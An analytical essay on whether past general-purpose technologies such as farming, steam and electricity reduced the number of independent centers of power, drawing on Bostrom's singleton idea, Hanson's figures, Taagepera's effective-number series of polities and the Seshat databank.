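# Did past general-purpose technologies reduce the number of independent centers of power?

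## The claim and how to count centers of power

A general-purpose technology is one that people come to use across most of an economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Economists have mostly studied how these technologies affected growth. A smaller literature covers their effects on power, in particular whether each technology wave reduced the number of centers of power. A technology wave is the period in which one of these technologies, or a cluster of them, spreads through a society. A center of power is a body that can make and carry out major decisions on its own authority and that no other body can readily overrule. An independent kingdom meets this definition, but a province whose governor the capital can dismiss at will does not.

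There has plainly been some reduction in the number of independent centers of power. Twelve thousand years ago people lived in small groups that answered to nobody outside them, and now about two hundred states claim nearly all the land on Earth. People who have thought about where this leads disagree about the pattern.

### Two readings of one record

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the stages of this change as hunter-gatherer bands, chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, followed by multinational organizations, regional alliances and other institutions of global governance. He wrote that extrapolating the trend "points to the creation of a singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including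 taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic containing a great variety of groups pursuing their own ends. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

Bostrom gives no numbers for his sequence of stages. Each stage adds a level of organization, which is different from removing a center of power. When states form a regional alliance, they create a body above themselves, but the world has as many centers as before as long as each member can refuse the alliance's decisions or leave. Bostrom also did not rely only on the trend. He thought that surveillance, communication technology and AI might help a singleton to form and that cryptography might hinder some kinds of singleton. He noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly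 out of world wars, which are a different kind of cause from new technologies.

Economist Robin Hanson saw the pioneers' advantages shrink over the same period. His 2008 Overcoming Bias post, *History of Transition Inequality*, asks how far the groups that first mastered a new mode of growth outbred everyone else. Among the first humans with the decisive brain innovation, whatever it was, at some points a few thousand individuals at most gave rise to everybody now alive. The first farmers did less well. By his figures, invading farmers supplied 20 to 50 percent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and the rest came from earlier locals who picked up the new techniques fast enough to survive. For industry, he took Western Europe as the pioneer. It held about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500 and about 4 percent when he wrote. He judged it unlikely that more than half of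 the people now alive descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, which put their gain below a factor of 2.5.

Hanson gave three reasons for the shrinkage in a follow-up, *Outside View of Singularity*, also on Overcoming Bias. First, if a pioneer's lead lasts a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time, it spans fewer generations as doubling times shorten. Second, people got better at sharing information, so techniques that once spread only when their holders displaced their neighbors could spread by imitation. Third, groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on outsiders. Hanson expected the next transition to bring only moderate inequality too. One reader objected that rivals cannot copy software kept on a private server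 as easily as they could copy farming and factory methods, which would weaken the argument from imitation.

Several of Hanson's figures need correcting. He gives a ceiling of 2.5, but half of the world divided by 18 percent is 2.8. The economic historian Angus Maddison, in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), estimated that Western Europe had 57 million of the world's 438 million people in 1500. Starting from that share, 13 percent, raises the ceiling to 3.8, though Maddison warned that estimates for the centuries before 1820 contain a good deal of conjecture.

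The correction is bigger for farming. Mies and Mathieson (2026), in *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, put farmer ancestry at about 80 percent in the mixed populations of Europe's first farming era. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, fitted simulations of the farmers' spread to the genomes of 67 prehistoric people. They inferred a migration out of Anatolia in which the farmers' effective population (roughly, the breeding population that the genetic diversity implies) was about five times that of the hunter-gatherers, with more mixing over time. Farming therefore arrived in Europe mainly with farmers who absorbed the locals, and Hanson's picture of locals who learned in time describes the smaller part of what happened there.

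The ordering of his cases still holds, with nearly everything for the first humans, four fifths for farmers in Europe, and at most half for Western Europeans. But the figures measure different things, because the farming figure is a share of one region's later population and the industrial figure is a multiple of a share of world population.

The more serious problem is that counting descendants does not measure power. Hanson allowed that Western Europe had gained more in GDP than in people, and a reader commented under his post that the relevant inequalities were those "of power, as vague as that is". In Maddison's population table, Western Europe held 14.6 percent of the world's people in 1913, hardly more than in 1500, and adding the whole population of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand brings the figure only to 21 percent. Yet in that year Britain, with 46 million people,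 ruled an India of 304 million, and a count of descendants would not show this.

Bostrom and Hanson can also both be right. Suppose a new weapon spreads quickly among five large states and lets each conquer its small neighbors. None of the five gains much on the other four, as Hanson would expect, but the number of independent centers of power still falls sharply.

### Which technologies belong on the list

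Most later writers start from the definition in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). Under that definition, many other sectors use the technology as an input, the technology has inherent room to improve, and progress in it makes research in those sectors more productive, so that improvements in each lead to further improvements in the other. The paper's main examples are the steam engine and the electric motor, with semiconductors and computers as the likely successors.

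Scholars disagree about how many technologies meet this standard. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, describe a split between those who recognize only two or three since the industrial revolution (steam, electrification and, with more doubt, information technology) and those who list many. The three economists prefer the long list. Their definition requires wide use but not many different uses, so it includes the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship and the railway. Their 2005 book, *Economic Transformations*, lists 24 technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book, wondered why it included ships and printing but not the screw, which almost any mechanical device needs. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) has a much shorter list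 of seven historical examples. None is older than the steam engine, and the list includes chemical engineering but not the railway.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey refuse to define general-purpose technologies by their effects on the whole economy, since a researcher who does so can no longer ask whether the effects always follow. Their example is lasers, which meet the definition but disrupted very little because they fitted into the existing economy. Similarly, a historian who counts a technology as general-purpose because it remade states has assumed part of the conclusion. Bekar and colleagues partly do this themselves, since one of their six identifying traits is that the technology's offshoots typically include some that transform society and politics.

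The waves with usable evidence about power are farming, iron, printing, steam with the railways, electricity with mass production, and digital technology. The comparison also needs gunpowder, because historians have long connected it with the end of small walled powers. It is missing from the list of 24, presumably because most of the economy had no use for it.

### Three claims in one sentence

People use "technology concentrates power" to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

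The trend claim is that there are fewer centers of power now than in the distant past. Two reliable counts, one early and one late, would show whether this is true.

The escalation claim is that each technology wave concentrated power more than the wave before it. Testing it requires counts made the same way at the start and end of every wave. The trend claim can be true while the escalation claim is false. If nine tenths of the decline in the number of centers happened before the invention of printing, the world would still have far fewer centers than it once had, but the later waves would have contributed little.

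The causal claim is that technology brought about the concentration of power. Even accurate counts cannot establish this alone, because population, trade, taxation and war changed along with the tools. A wave's leading technology can also have played a smaller economic role than people commonly assume. Mokyr reports that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar regard steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution between 1760 and 1830. If steam did not drive the economic changes of those decades, a historian would need separate evidence that it drove the political ones.

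Someone who argues from history that AI will concentrate power more than electricity did needs both the escalation claim and the causal claim. The trend claim alone is not enough, because it could be true even if the process ended long ago.

### Among states, inside states, among firms

Centers of power can be counted at three levels: polities, the bodies that share authority within a polity, and firms. A polity is an independent political unit of any size, from a self-governing village to an empire. A firm is a center of power only in a weaker sense, because the state that charters it can usually overrule it, but large firms make many decisions that governments leave to them.

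These counts can move in opposite directions. For example, ten kingdoms, each with a king whom nobody can overrule, might unite in a federation whose constitution divides authority among a president, two legislative chambers, a supreme court and ten provincial governments with their own taxes and police. The number of polities would fall from ten to one, while the number of bodies with their own authority within a polity would rise from one to fourteen. The two counts can't be added together, and they don't show that power is more dispersed among the fourteen bodies than it was among the ten kings, since a provincial government cannot make war and a president with an army may one day ignore the other thirteen. But a historian who counted only polities would record a tenfold concentration of power, even though a peasant in one of the former kingdoms might have seen power become more divided.

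There is some evidence that real states behave a little like this. Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018), in *A general theory of power concentration*, compared most sovereign states, with data reaching back to the nineteenth century, and found that authority is less concentrated in polities with more people, a pattern they suggest may be a "law" of politics. They explain it by heterogeneity and trust. Plausibly, a large population contains more groups with different wants, and such groups are less willing to leave everything to one ruler. Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Concentration*, extend the argument to the horizontal division of power (among the branches of a central government) and the vertical one (between the center and the regions).

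Older societies fit the law less well. Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 premodern societies, published in *Science Advances*, in which archaeologists scored 40 cases for hierarchy, bureaucracy and the inclusion of citizens. Population was only weakly related to the concentration of power. It mattered more whether rulers taxed their own people broadly or lived off sources of revenue that a few could monopolize, such as mines, long-distance trade, coerced labor and war. This suggests that modern institutions may partly explain the pattern in the modern data. Power is also less concentrated in large states than in small ones only on average, which does not tell us what happens when a conqueror turns several small states into a large one. Fewer polities sometimes go with more sharing of power inside each, but we cannot infer one from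 the other, so we have to measure both.

### Raw count and effective number

The simplest measure is the raw count of units, which ignores size and so gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. The count also depends heavily on the researcher's threshold for inclusion. The ancient world had enormous numbers of polities if self-governing villages count, but few if only kingdoms do.

The effective number weights the units by size. The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced it in 1979 to count parties in a parliament, and Taagepera also used it on empires. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the total that each unit holds, then

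N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

In a world of four states that hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the population, the squared shares are 0.2025, 0.0841, 0.0441 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.3332, and one divided by 0.3332 is 3.00. The raw count is 4, but this world is as concentrated as one with three states of equal population. The sum of squares is also the chance that two people picked at random live in the same state, here about one in three. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure the concentration of firms in a market.

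Changes in the small units barely affect the effective number. If the 5 percent state breaks into five equal states, the raw count doubles from 4 to 8, but the effective number rises only from 3.00 to 3.02. A merger of any two of the original four states lowers the raw count to 3, but the effective number depends on which two merge. It falls to 2.64 if the largest state annexes the smallest, and to 2.20 if the two middle states unite, because their union creates a second very large state.

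In practice, the two measures differ widely. By Maddison's figures for 2001, China had 20.7 percent of the world's people, India 16.6 percent and the United States 4.6 percent. Those three shares alone limit the effective number of states by population to at most 13.7, and including every other country's share lowers it further. The raw count at the time was about 190.

The effective number also has weaknesses. It depends on how states are weighted. The United States would count for far more if the weight were economic output, and so would Russia if it were land area. No measure of size distinguishes an independent state from a client state that takes orders from a neighbor.

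### What "more than the last" means

The word "more" in the escalation claim is also ambiguous. An invented history of three waves shows how much depends on its meaning.

| Wave | Polities at start and end | Length | Absolute fall | Proportional fall | Fall per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 to 500 | 1,000 years | 500 | 50% | 50 |
| B | 500 to 200 | 300 years | 300 | 60% | 100 |
| C | 200 to 120 | 50 years | 80 | 40% | 160 |

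Each wave concentrated power less than the one before if we measure the absolute fall in the number of centers of power. If we measure the proportional fall, there is no steady trend, and wave B concentrated power the most. If we measure the fall per century, each wave concentrated power more than the one before, so the escalation claim is true.

None of these measures is neutral. Absolute falls must eventually shrink, because a world with 200 polities cannot lose 500, so anyone who uses this measure has nearly ruled out escalation before looking at any data. By this measure, the step from two polities to one, which would create a singleton, is also no bigger than the loss of one village among thousands. Proportional falls capture that step better, because going from two to one counts as a halving, just like going from 1,000 to 500. For most purposes, proportional fall is the fairest of the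 three measures.

Fall per century has the opposite bias. It makes recent waves look larger because they have been short, and a modest change over a few decades becomes a high rate. It also depends on dates that nobody can fix with much confidence. Bekar and colleagues stress that general-purpose technologies build up gradually and seldom have a definite beginning or end. They object to the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau dating the electricity era from 1894 to 1930, arguing that electricity still enables new inventions and that any end date lies well in the future. If wave C in the invented history actually took 100 years to bring about the same fall, its rate would drop from 160 polities per century to 80, below wave B's, and the rates would no longer show an escalation.

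## Counts of polities over five thousand years

Rein Taagepera, who helped devise the effective number, compiled a worldwide series of it from the first Egyptian kingdoms to 1995 in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). He weighted polities in two ways, by land area and by population. Weighted by area, the effective number fell at a roughly constant proportional rate over the whole period. Weighted by population, it fell until about AD 100 and has had no lasting fall since.

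### Polities as patches on a map

A polity is hard to define in a way that covers both a Sumerian city and the Soviet Union, so Taagepera counted whatever historical atlases print in a separate color. He measured most of the patches with a planimeter, an instrument that gives the area inside a traced outline. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Size and duration of empires* (1978), he allowed for an error of about 10 percent in each area. For the population series, he combined the borders with published estimates of each region's population, which adds another source of error.

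The atlases leave much of the ancient world blank. Taagepera assumed that people in the blank areas always answered to some authority, even if only the head of a family, so he treated these areas as many tiny polities. Nobody knows how many there were, but small units barely affect the effective number. In his example, the two largest members of a system hold 53 and 17 percent. The effective number is 3.23 if the other 30 percent belongs to countless tiny units, and 2.82 if it belongs to two units of 15 percent each.

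In 1925, Britain, the Soviet Union and France held about 34, 21 and 15 million square kilometers of the world's 133 million (Taagepera leaves out Antarctica). With those three shares, the effective number of polities could be no higher than 9.7. Taagepera's figure for that year, which includes all the other states, is 9.

However, the effective number by area mostly reflects the size of the largest empire. Around 500 BC, Persia held 5.5 million square kilometers. If every other polity had been negligibly small, the effective number would have been (133/5.5)², or 585, and Taagepera's figure for the period is around 600. The same calculation for the Mongol empire, with 24 million square kilometers, gives 31, and his figure is 30. The fall from 600 to 30 between the Persians and the Mongols therefore shows that the largest empire grew more than fourfold, but is almost no guide to how many small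 polities survived around it.

The distortion is greatest at the beginning. Taagepera suggested that, before the first states, each independent group might have controlled about 100 square kilometers, which gives 1.33 million groups. If Egypt then unites 0.25 million square kilometers, as it did soon after 3000 BC, it absorbs 2,500 groups and the raw count falls by 0.2 percent. But the effective number falls by 82 percent, from 1.33 million to about 233,000, although nothing has changed for anyone outside the Nile valley. Taagepera conceded that the effective number is hard to visualize for a world like this and advised readers to treat it simply as a measure of fragmentation.

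### The fall by area

The curve that Taagepera fitted to the area series is

N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year, negative for years BC. The curve gives an effective number of 1,300 at the start of the Christian era and a fall of about 0.19 percent a year. The halving time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the rate, 0.693/0.0019, or 365 years. The r² of the fit, which is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.90. The actual values stay within a factor of ten of the curve, which is a wide band. For a year in which the curve gives 100, the real figure could be 10 or 1,000.

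Taagepera thought the effective number of polities may have been as high as a million before the first states. Over the next 2,400 years it fell to about 10,000 whenever there were large empires in the Near East, India and China, and rose again, at times above 100,000, when they broke up. Until 650 BC it had never gone below 8,000, but it dropped suddenly between 650 and 500 BC and has never since risen above 1,300. The Mongols briefly reduced it to 30, and it has stayed below 30 since 1800. It reached its lowest value, 9, in 1925, when the British empire was at its largest. By 1990 it had risen to 19, and the Soviet breakup raised it to 24.

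There were very long setbacks on the way. In the late 1100s the largest state in the world, the Jurchen empire in northern China, covered 2.3 million square kilometers, less than half the area of Persia seventeen centuries earlier.

The figure of 24 is for 1995, but it should still be roughly right. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, found that since 1800 between six and ten states at a time have held more than 2 percent of the world's dry land. Three or four states usually enter or leave this group in each half century, but there has been unusually little change since 2000. The major change came earlier, as the share of dry land ruled from European capitals fell from 64 percent in 1925 to 21 percent now, most of it in Siberia.

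### The fall by population, which stopped

For population, Taagepera's curve is

N = 31 e^(−0.0008t)

with an r² of only 0.68 and a halving time of 866 years. A steady decline describes this series badly. The effective number by population started at about a thousand and was down to about 5 by AD 100. It then fluctuated for seventeen centuries without any trend, returned to about 5 after 1800, and rose gradually from 1900 to reach 15 in 1995. The fitted curve gives 6.3 for that year. Measured by population, the world of 1995 was about three times as fragmented as the world of the Han and Roman emperors.

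Nemčok and Taagepera estimate in *World population boom and stall* that around AD 100 more than half of the world's people lived in the Han empire in China, the Roman empire, or the Kushan empire in Central Asia and northern India. All three broke up within a few generations. Later empires ruled far more land, but much of it was steppe, desert and tundra, which added little to their share of the world's population.

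China accounts for much of the pattern. Since about 500 BC, whenever one state held the Chinese heartland, it was usually by far the most populous state in the world, and its squared share dominated the sum. The territory of today's People's Republic had 35 percent of the world's people in AD 200 and 37 percent in 1800. A state with 37 percent limits the effective number to at most 7.3, however finely everyone else is divided. By 1995 China's share had dropped to 21 percent, the lowest in at least 1,300 years, which raised the limit to 22.7. Part of the rise since 1800 therefore came from faster population growth outside China and did not require any state to break up. India overtook China in 2023, so the world now has two very populous states of similar size instead of one.

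Taagepera expected the two series to be related. The effective number by population cannot be less than 1, and it should not exceed the number by area, because large states tend to form where people already live. With no other information, he took the geometric mean of these two limits, which makes the number by population the square root of the number by area. This rule works well over the long run. It exactly fits a million by area and a thousand by population, and roughly fits 30 and 5. But for 1995 it predicts 4.9 by population, a third of the actual figure.

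The area and population series differ over the past two thousand years, and the population series seems the better guide for counting centers of power. Canada, for example, ranks near the top by area largely because of land where hardly anybody lives. However, the population data are worse, and neither weight measures power directly. Taagepera also calculated an effective number weighted by economic output for 1975 and got 10, compared with 14 by population and 21 by area, but nobody can extend that series very far back.

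### Villages before states

Both series begin with the first states, when people had already been farming for thousands of years. To see what happened during the first technology wave, we need a raw count that includes villages. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro attempted one in 1978. Taagepera reports his estimate as fewer than 200,000 independent political units around 9000 BC, rising to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. In a 2005 talk, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro put the peak at about half a million around 1500 BC and the present number at 193.

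Carneiro had worked among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in an independent village of about 145 people. In places like this, a farming village grew until it split into two independent villages. When villages fought, the losers could move away and clear another piece of forest, so war did not produce larger polities. War did produce them where deserts, mountains or the sea left the losers with nowhere to go. Villages kept splitting long after the first states appeared. After about 1500 BC, larger polities began to absorb villages faster than new ones formed.

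If Carneiro was right, farming roughly tripled the number of polities before that number began to fall, and the first technology wave contradicts the claim that each wave left fewer centers of power than the one before. The raw count would also have kept rising for well over a thousand years after 3000 BC as villages multiplied, while Egypt lowered the effective number.

His peak looks too high, though. Nemčok and Taagepera put the world's population in 1000 BC at around 42 million. Divided among 600,000 units, that is 70 people each, and fewer if we exclude the millions who lived in Egypt, China and other states. If the typical village was as large as the Kuikuru one, there could have been at most 290,000. This is still more than 200,000, and the number of villages very likely grew as the population of villagers did, but the increase could have been well short of a tripling.

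### Runners, riders and engineers

Taagepera attributes the growth of empires mainly to the speed of messages. *More People, Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) divides history into the ages of runner empires (3000 to 600 BC), rider empires (600 BC to AD 1800) and engineer empires (since 1800).

The reasoning is that a ruler can hold a distant province only if news of a revolt reaches the capital, and orders go back, before the revolt succeeds. Until about 700 BC no empire exceeded roughly 1.3 million square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of 650 kilometers. A messenger without relays covered at most 100 kilometers a day, so the border was about a week from the capital. Persia then built stations where messengers could change horses, and learned to give provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes. Its empire covered 5 million square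 kilometers, equivalent to a radius of about 1,300 kilometers. China later divided each province among three officials who watched one another. In the third age, steamships freed messages from the limits of horses and sails, and the telegraph made them almost instantaneous.

This is a plausible account, but Taagepera has changed it over time. In 1978 he traced the first phase to cities and the second mainly to the delegation of power. He thought the third, which he then dated from 1600, began because European technology was improving so fast that Europeans could conquer other peoples before those peoples copied it. He pointed out that long-distance messages hardly sped up before the telegraph, which came too late to explain the Spanish or Russian empires. He also argued that such an expansion was bound to reverse once the conquered peoples had caught up technologically. This is close to Hanson's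 point about imitation, applied to states. The 1997 paper moved the start of the third phase to somewhere between 1600 and 1800, and the book puts it at 1800.

The phases also don't match the list of general-purpose technologies well. The list doesn't include relay stations or dismissible governors, and printing spread in the middle of the rider age. Only the engineer age begins with a technology that everyone counts as general-purpose.

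Still, the phases allow a rough test of the escalation claim. The table uses the low points of Taagepera's area series, which show how far concentration went in each phase.

| Phase | Effective number by area | Proportional fall | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, 3200 to 650 BC | 1,000,000 to 8,000 | 99.2% | 366 |
| Rider, 650 BC to AD 1800 | 8,000 to 30 | 99.6% | 304 |
| Engineer, 1800 to 1925 | 30 to 9 | 70% | 72 |
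| Engineer, 1800 to 1995 | 30 to 24 | 20% | 606 |

From 1800 to 1995, the effective number of polities declined more slowly than in either of the earlier phases, and measured by population it tripled from 5 to 15. There was a good case for escalation in 1925, when the effective number had been halving every 72 years, four times as fast as in the rider age, but most of that fall had been reversed by 1995.

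The comparison between the first two phases is less secure because the starting figure of a million is a guess. Taagepera thought the true value might have been as low as 100,000. If so, the number halved every 700 years in the runner age and every 304 years in the rider age, which is a clear acceleration. The guess does not affect the halving time for the engineer age.

An exponential decline, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fits the series with an r² of 0.90. If concentration had been speeding up, the series would curve downward on that scale. With a halving time of 365 years, the number of polities would fall by 85 percent during a technology wave that takes a thousand years to spread, and by 9 percent during one that takes fifty. Technology waves have become shorter, so if the exponential is right, later waves concentrated power by a smaller proportion than earlier ones,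 but at the same rate per century.

This is evidence against escalation, but it is weaker than the r² suggests. The series falls from about a million to 24, and many different curves with a drop that large would fit it well. Taagepera chose the exponential because it is the simplest and he had no theoretical reason to expect the rate to change. In 1997 he did not compare it with a curve whose rate increases. In 1978 he had fitted a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling, to the peaks in the combined area of the three largest empires. It fit slightly better than the exponential, and it implies that concentration is slowing.

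The best argument for escalation in these data is that the number of polities has rebounded so little since the British Empire fell. Taagepera admitted that the effective number dropped no more steeply from the Mongols to the British than from the Caliphate to the Mongols, and that the third phase was therefore "not yet quite certain", but the limited rebound seemed new to him. In 1300 the Mongols held 24 million square kilometers, and a century later the largest state, Timur's, held 4 million. A century after the British peak, Russia still has 17 million. In the rider age, breakups repeatedly sent the effective number back to nearly 1,000. Taagepera calculated that it would still be under 30 if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Canada lost Quebec, China lost Tibet, and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region.

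Modern technology may therefore have raised the minimum size of the largest states more than their maximum size. But individual empires have not become more durable. Taagepera measured how long large polities stayed above half their maximum size and found no change over five thousand years. The median was 130 years among the 78 that had run their full course, compared with 110 years for the British empire.

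### How far to trust the maps

Historians have found errors in the underlying data. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires*, a post by a historian of the ancient world on the blog Book and Sword, notes that the 1978 list gives the Medes in Iran an empire of 3 million square kilometers in 600 BC. By the 1990s most specialists had concluded that there was probably no such empire. The post also puts Persia at 6.9 million square kilometers instead of 5.5 million.

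Neither correction changes the overall picture. Without the Medes, the great drop in the effective number begins with the Persians, about half a century later. Counting Persia as larger lowers the effective number from 585 to 372, which is a big change for one date but a small one for a series that strays from its trend by up to a factor of ten. Missing empires, such as the eight that Peter Turchin and his colleagues added to Taagepera's list, matter even less because an empire of a million square kilometers holds less than 1 percent of the land.

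Deciding which polities count as independent can matter much more. Taagepera left Eastern Europe and Mongolia out of the Soviet total after 1945 because they were formally separate states, although Moscow could overrule their governments. His British total for 1925 includes Canada and Australia, which by then had elected governments that London could not readily overrule. Counting those two as separate polities raises the effective number for 1925 from 9 to about 15 and makes the rebound since then smaller. The record low is therefore due as much to atlases showing the Dominions as British as to the power of the British government.

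Another problem is that Taagepera treated the whole planet as one system for all five thousand years. He knew that the Americas and Australia had little or no contact with the rest of the world for most of that time, but thought leaving them out would create more difficulties than it solved. Scholars disagree on this point. *Uneven Political Development* cites Gerhard Lenski, who held that humanity has formed a single system since modern humans emerged, and Andre Gunder Frank and Barry Gills, who dated their world system from the first Mesopotamian cities.

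Taagepera argued that a good fit to the exponential would justify his assumption, but counting every continent from the start changes the numbers considerably. The Americas and Australia make up nearly two fifths of the dry land. Persia held 4.1 percent of the world's land but about 6.6 percent of the land in Africa and Eurasia. Counting only Africa and Eurasia lowers the effective number of polities in 500 BC from 585 to about 230. If Taagepera had started with those continents and added the others when ships connected them, his series would have begun lower, jumped after 1492, and shown a smaller total fall. For a ruler in 1400, that jump would have been real, because many more polities were suddenly within reach.

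The earliest values are the weakest part of the series. The estimate of a million polities comes from dividing the land into areas that a person can walk across in two hours. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) instead gives "tens of thousands" of tribes and states five thousand years ago. An effective number cannot exceed the raw count, so if the newer figure is right, the old series started at least ten times too high. The series would still show a long-term decline, since tens of thousands is far more than two hundred. But a lower starting point means a slower early decline, which makes the later decline look faster by comparison.

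### Dates for a world state

Several scholars have extended curves like these until only one polity is left, which would be a singleton if it really governed. Raoul Naroll (1967) gave even odds of a world state by 2200, Louis Marano (1973) projected one for 3500, and Carneiro (1978) projected one for about 2300. Taagepera's 1997 curves reach a single polity around 3800 by area and 4300 by population. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) moved these dates to 3700 and 5000 in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*. In a companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, they extrapolated the largest state's share of the world's land and people and got 4400 and 5300. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, coded the level of political integration in 289 archaeological cases instead of using these counts. They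 found that it had followed a quadratic curve for 12,000 years and concluded that a world state was likely by 5000.

| Forecast | Quantity extended into the future | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Size of the largest empires | Even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Raw count of polities | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number, by area and by population | 3800 and 4300 |
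| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, by area and by population | 3700 and 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's share of land and of people | 4400 and 5300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Level of political integration | By 5000 |

The two early dates rest on assumptions that later authors did not make. Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union of his day. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving Russia with about three quarters of its area. Carneiro's date requires the decline to keep accelerating. His count fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 193 in 2005, so it halved about every 260 years, and at that pace it would reach one around the year 4000. To reach one by 2300, it would have to halve about every 39 years. A raw count can fall that fast while states are absorbing the last independent villages, but once those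 are gone, each further reduction requires the end of a state.

Much of the spread among the later forecasts comes from small differences in slope. Taagepera's rate for population, 0.0008, is rounded, and the curve would reach one around the year 4580 if the true value is 0.00075, or around 4040 if it is 0.00085. The wide band around the area curve matters even more. Its lower edge touches one around 2600, so Taagepera considered even a short-lived world state highly unlikely before then. By the same reasoning, a world of two equal powers could appear briefly by 2200 but does not reach even odds until 3400.

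All of these dates assume that whatever drove the past trend will continue, and there are reasons to doubt that. Taagepera observed that empires often set size records by claiming nearly uninhabited land, and that none of it is left outside Antarctica. States can now grow only through conquest or voluntary union. In a review of the book, Gleditsch objected that it does not discuss the norm against taking territory by force, which has held since 1945. Hardly any large state has gained much land since then except by merging with another, and he thought states were more likely to keep splitting than to expand on a large scale. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues instead that decolonization has partly masked a continuing trend toward larger units, visible in the succession of leading powers from the Dutch to the British to the United States. That argument counts influence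 over other states as a kind of size, and atlases do not record such influence.

Bostrom wrote that extrapolating the trend points to a singleton. Extrapolating these figures gives the same result, most likely about two thousand years from now or later. Carneiro had earlier given a date for a world state, but when asked in 2005 how long one would take to develop, he said hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

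## Archaeological evidence on farming and the first states

The first states appeared several thousand years after the first farms. The earliest farming societies date from about 9600 BC. Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, put the first state at around 4000 BC. He defined a state as an independent political unit that covers many communities and has a central government able to collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and enforce laws.

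Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, found a shorter delay, most often about two thousand years, because they measured it from when farming had become common in a region. They studied 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BC and recorded when the first state of at least 100,000 square kilometers, about the size of South Korea, appeared. In 23 percent of the regions, no state that large had formed by AD 1500. Central Mexico took up farming at about the same time as southern Europe, around 6000 BC, but North America had no empire on the scale of Rome before Europeans arrived.

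In the meantime, Carneiro's count of independent units kept rising until 1500 or 1000 BC, and the number of languages seems to have followed a similar course. The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) reports an estimate of 4,500 to 6,200 languages twelve thousand years ago, tens of thousands at some point between 3,000 and 1,000 years ago, and about 7,500 today. Languages are only a rough guide to centers of power, since independent villages can share a language and an empire can contain hundreds. The early figures also come from models, because nobody recorded these languages. Still, both estimates suggest that farming first increased the number of separate communities, and that the decline came much later.

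It is less clear when most people came under the rule of states. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) follows the political scientist James C. Scott in dating this to about the 17th century. Nemčok and Taagepera estimate that three empires held more than half of humanity around AD 100, which seems to contradict him. Both can be right only if many people inside the empires' mapped borders rarely or never dealt with an official.

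### What Seshat records

Most of the recent statistical work on early states uses Seshat, a databank of past societies. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) describe how they built it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralized societies appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. For each of the 30 areas, research assistants working with historians and archaeologists identified the polity that held it at every century mark from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900, which produced a list of 414 polities.

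The team coded 51 variables for each polity and combined them into nine scores. Three scores measure size: the polity's population, its territory, and the population of its largest town. The others cover levels of hierarchy, specialized government (such as full-time officials and judges), infrastructure, record-keeping, kinds of written texts, and money.

All nine scores rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among polities. A single sum captured 77 percent of the variation, and all nine scores contributed about equally to it. The researchers also left out one region at a time and predicted each score there from the other eight, using relationships found in the rest of the world. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better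 than guessing the average, the median result was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had eight cases. *The two types of society* largely replicated the 2018 findings using a different method that sorts polities into clusters.

Seshat tracks places over time, so it can't be used to count the polities that existed. If the polity that holds a valley grows from a thousand people to a million, many neighbors have presumably lost their independence, but the databank has no count of them. The scores are also a poor guide to how rulers shared power. A polity's government score rises with professional soldiers, who may strengthen a ruler, and with judges and courts, which may restrain one. Turchin and colleagues planned to collect separate data on power-sharing to test the idea that autocracy was most common in chiefdoms and early states, and that institutions able to hold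 rulers to account came later.

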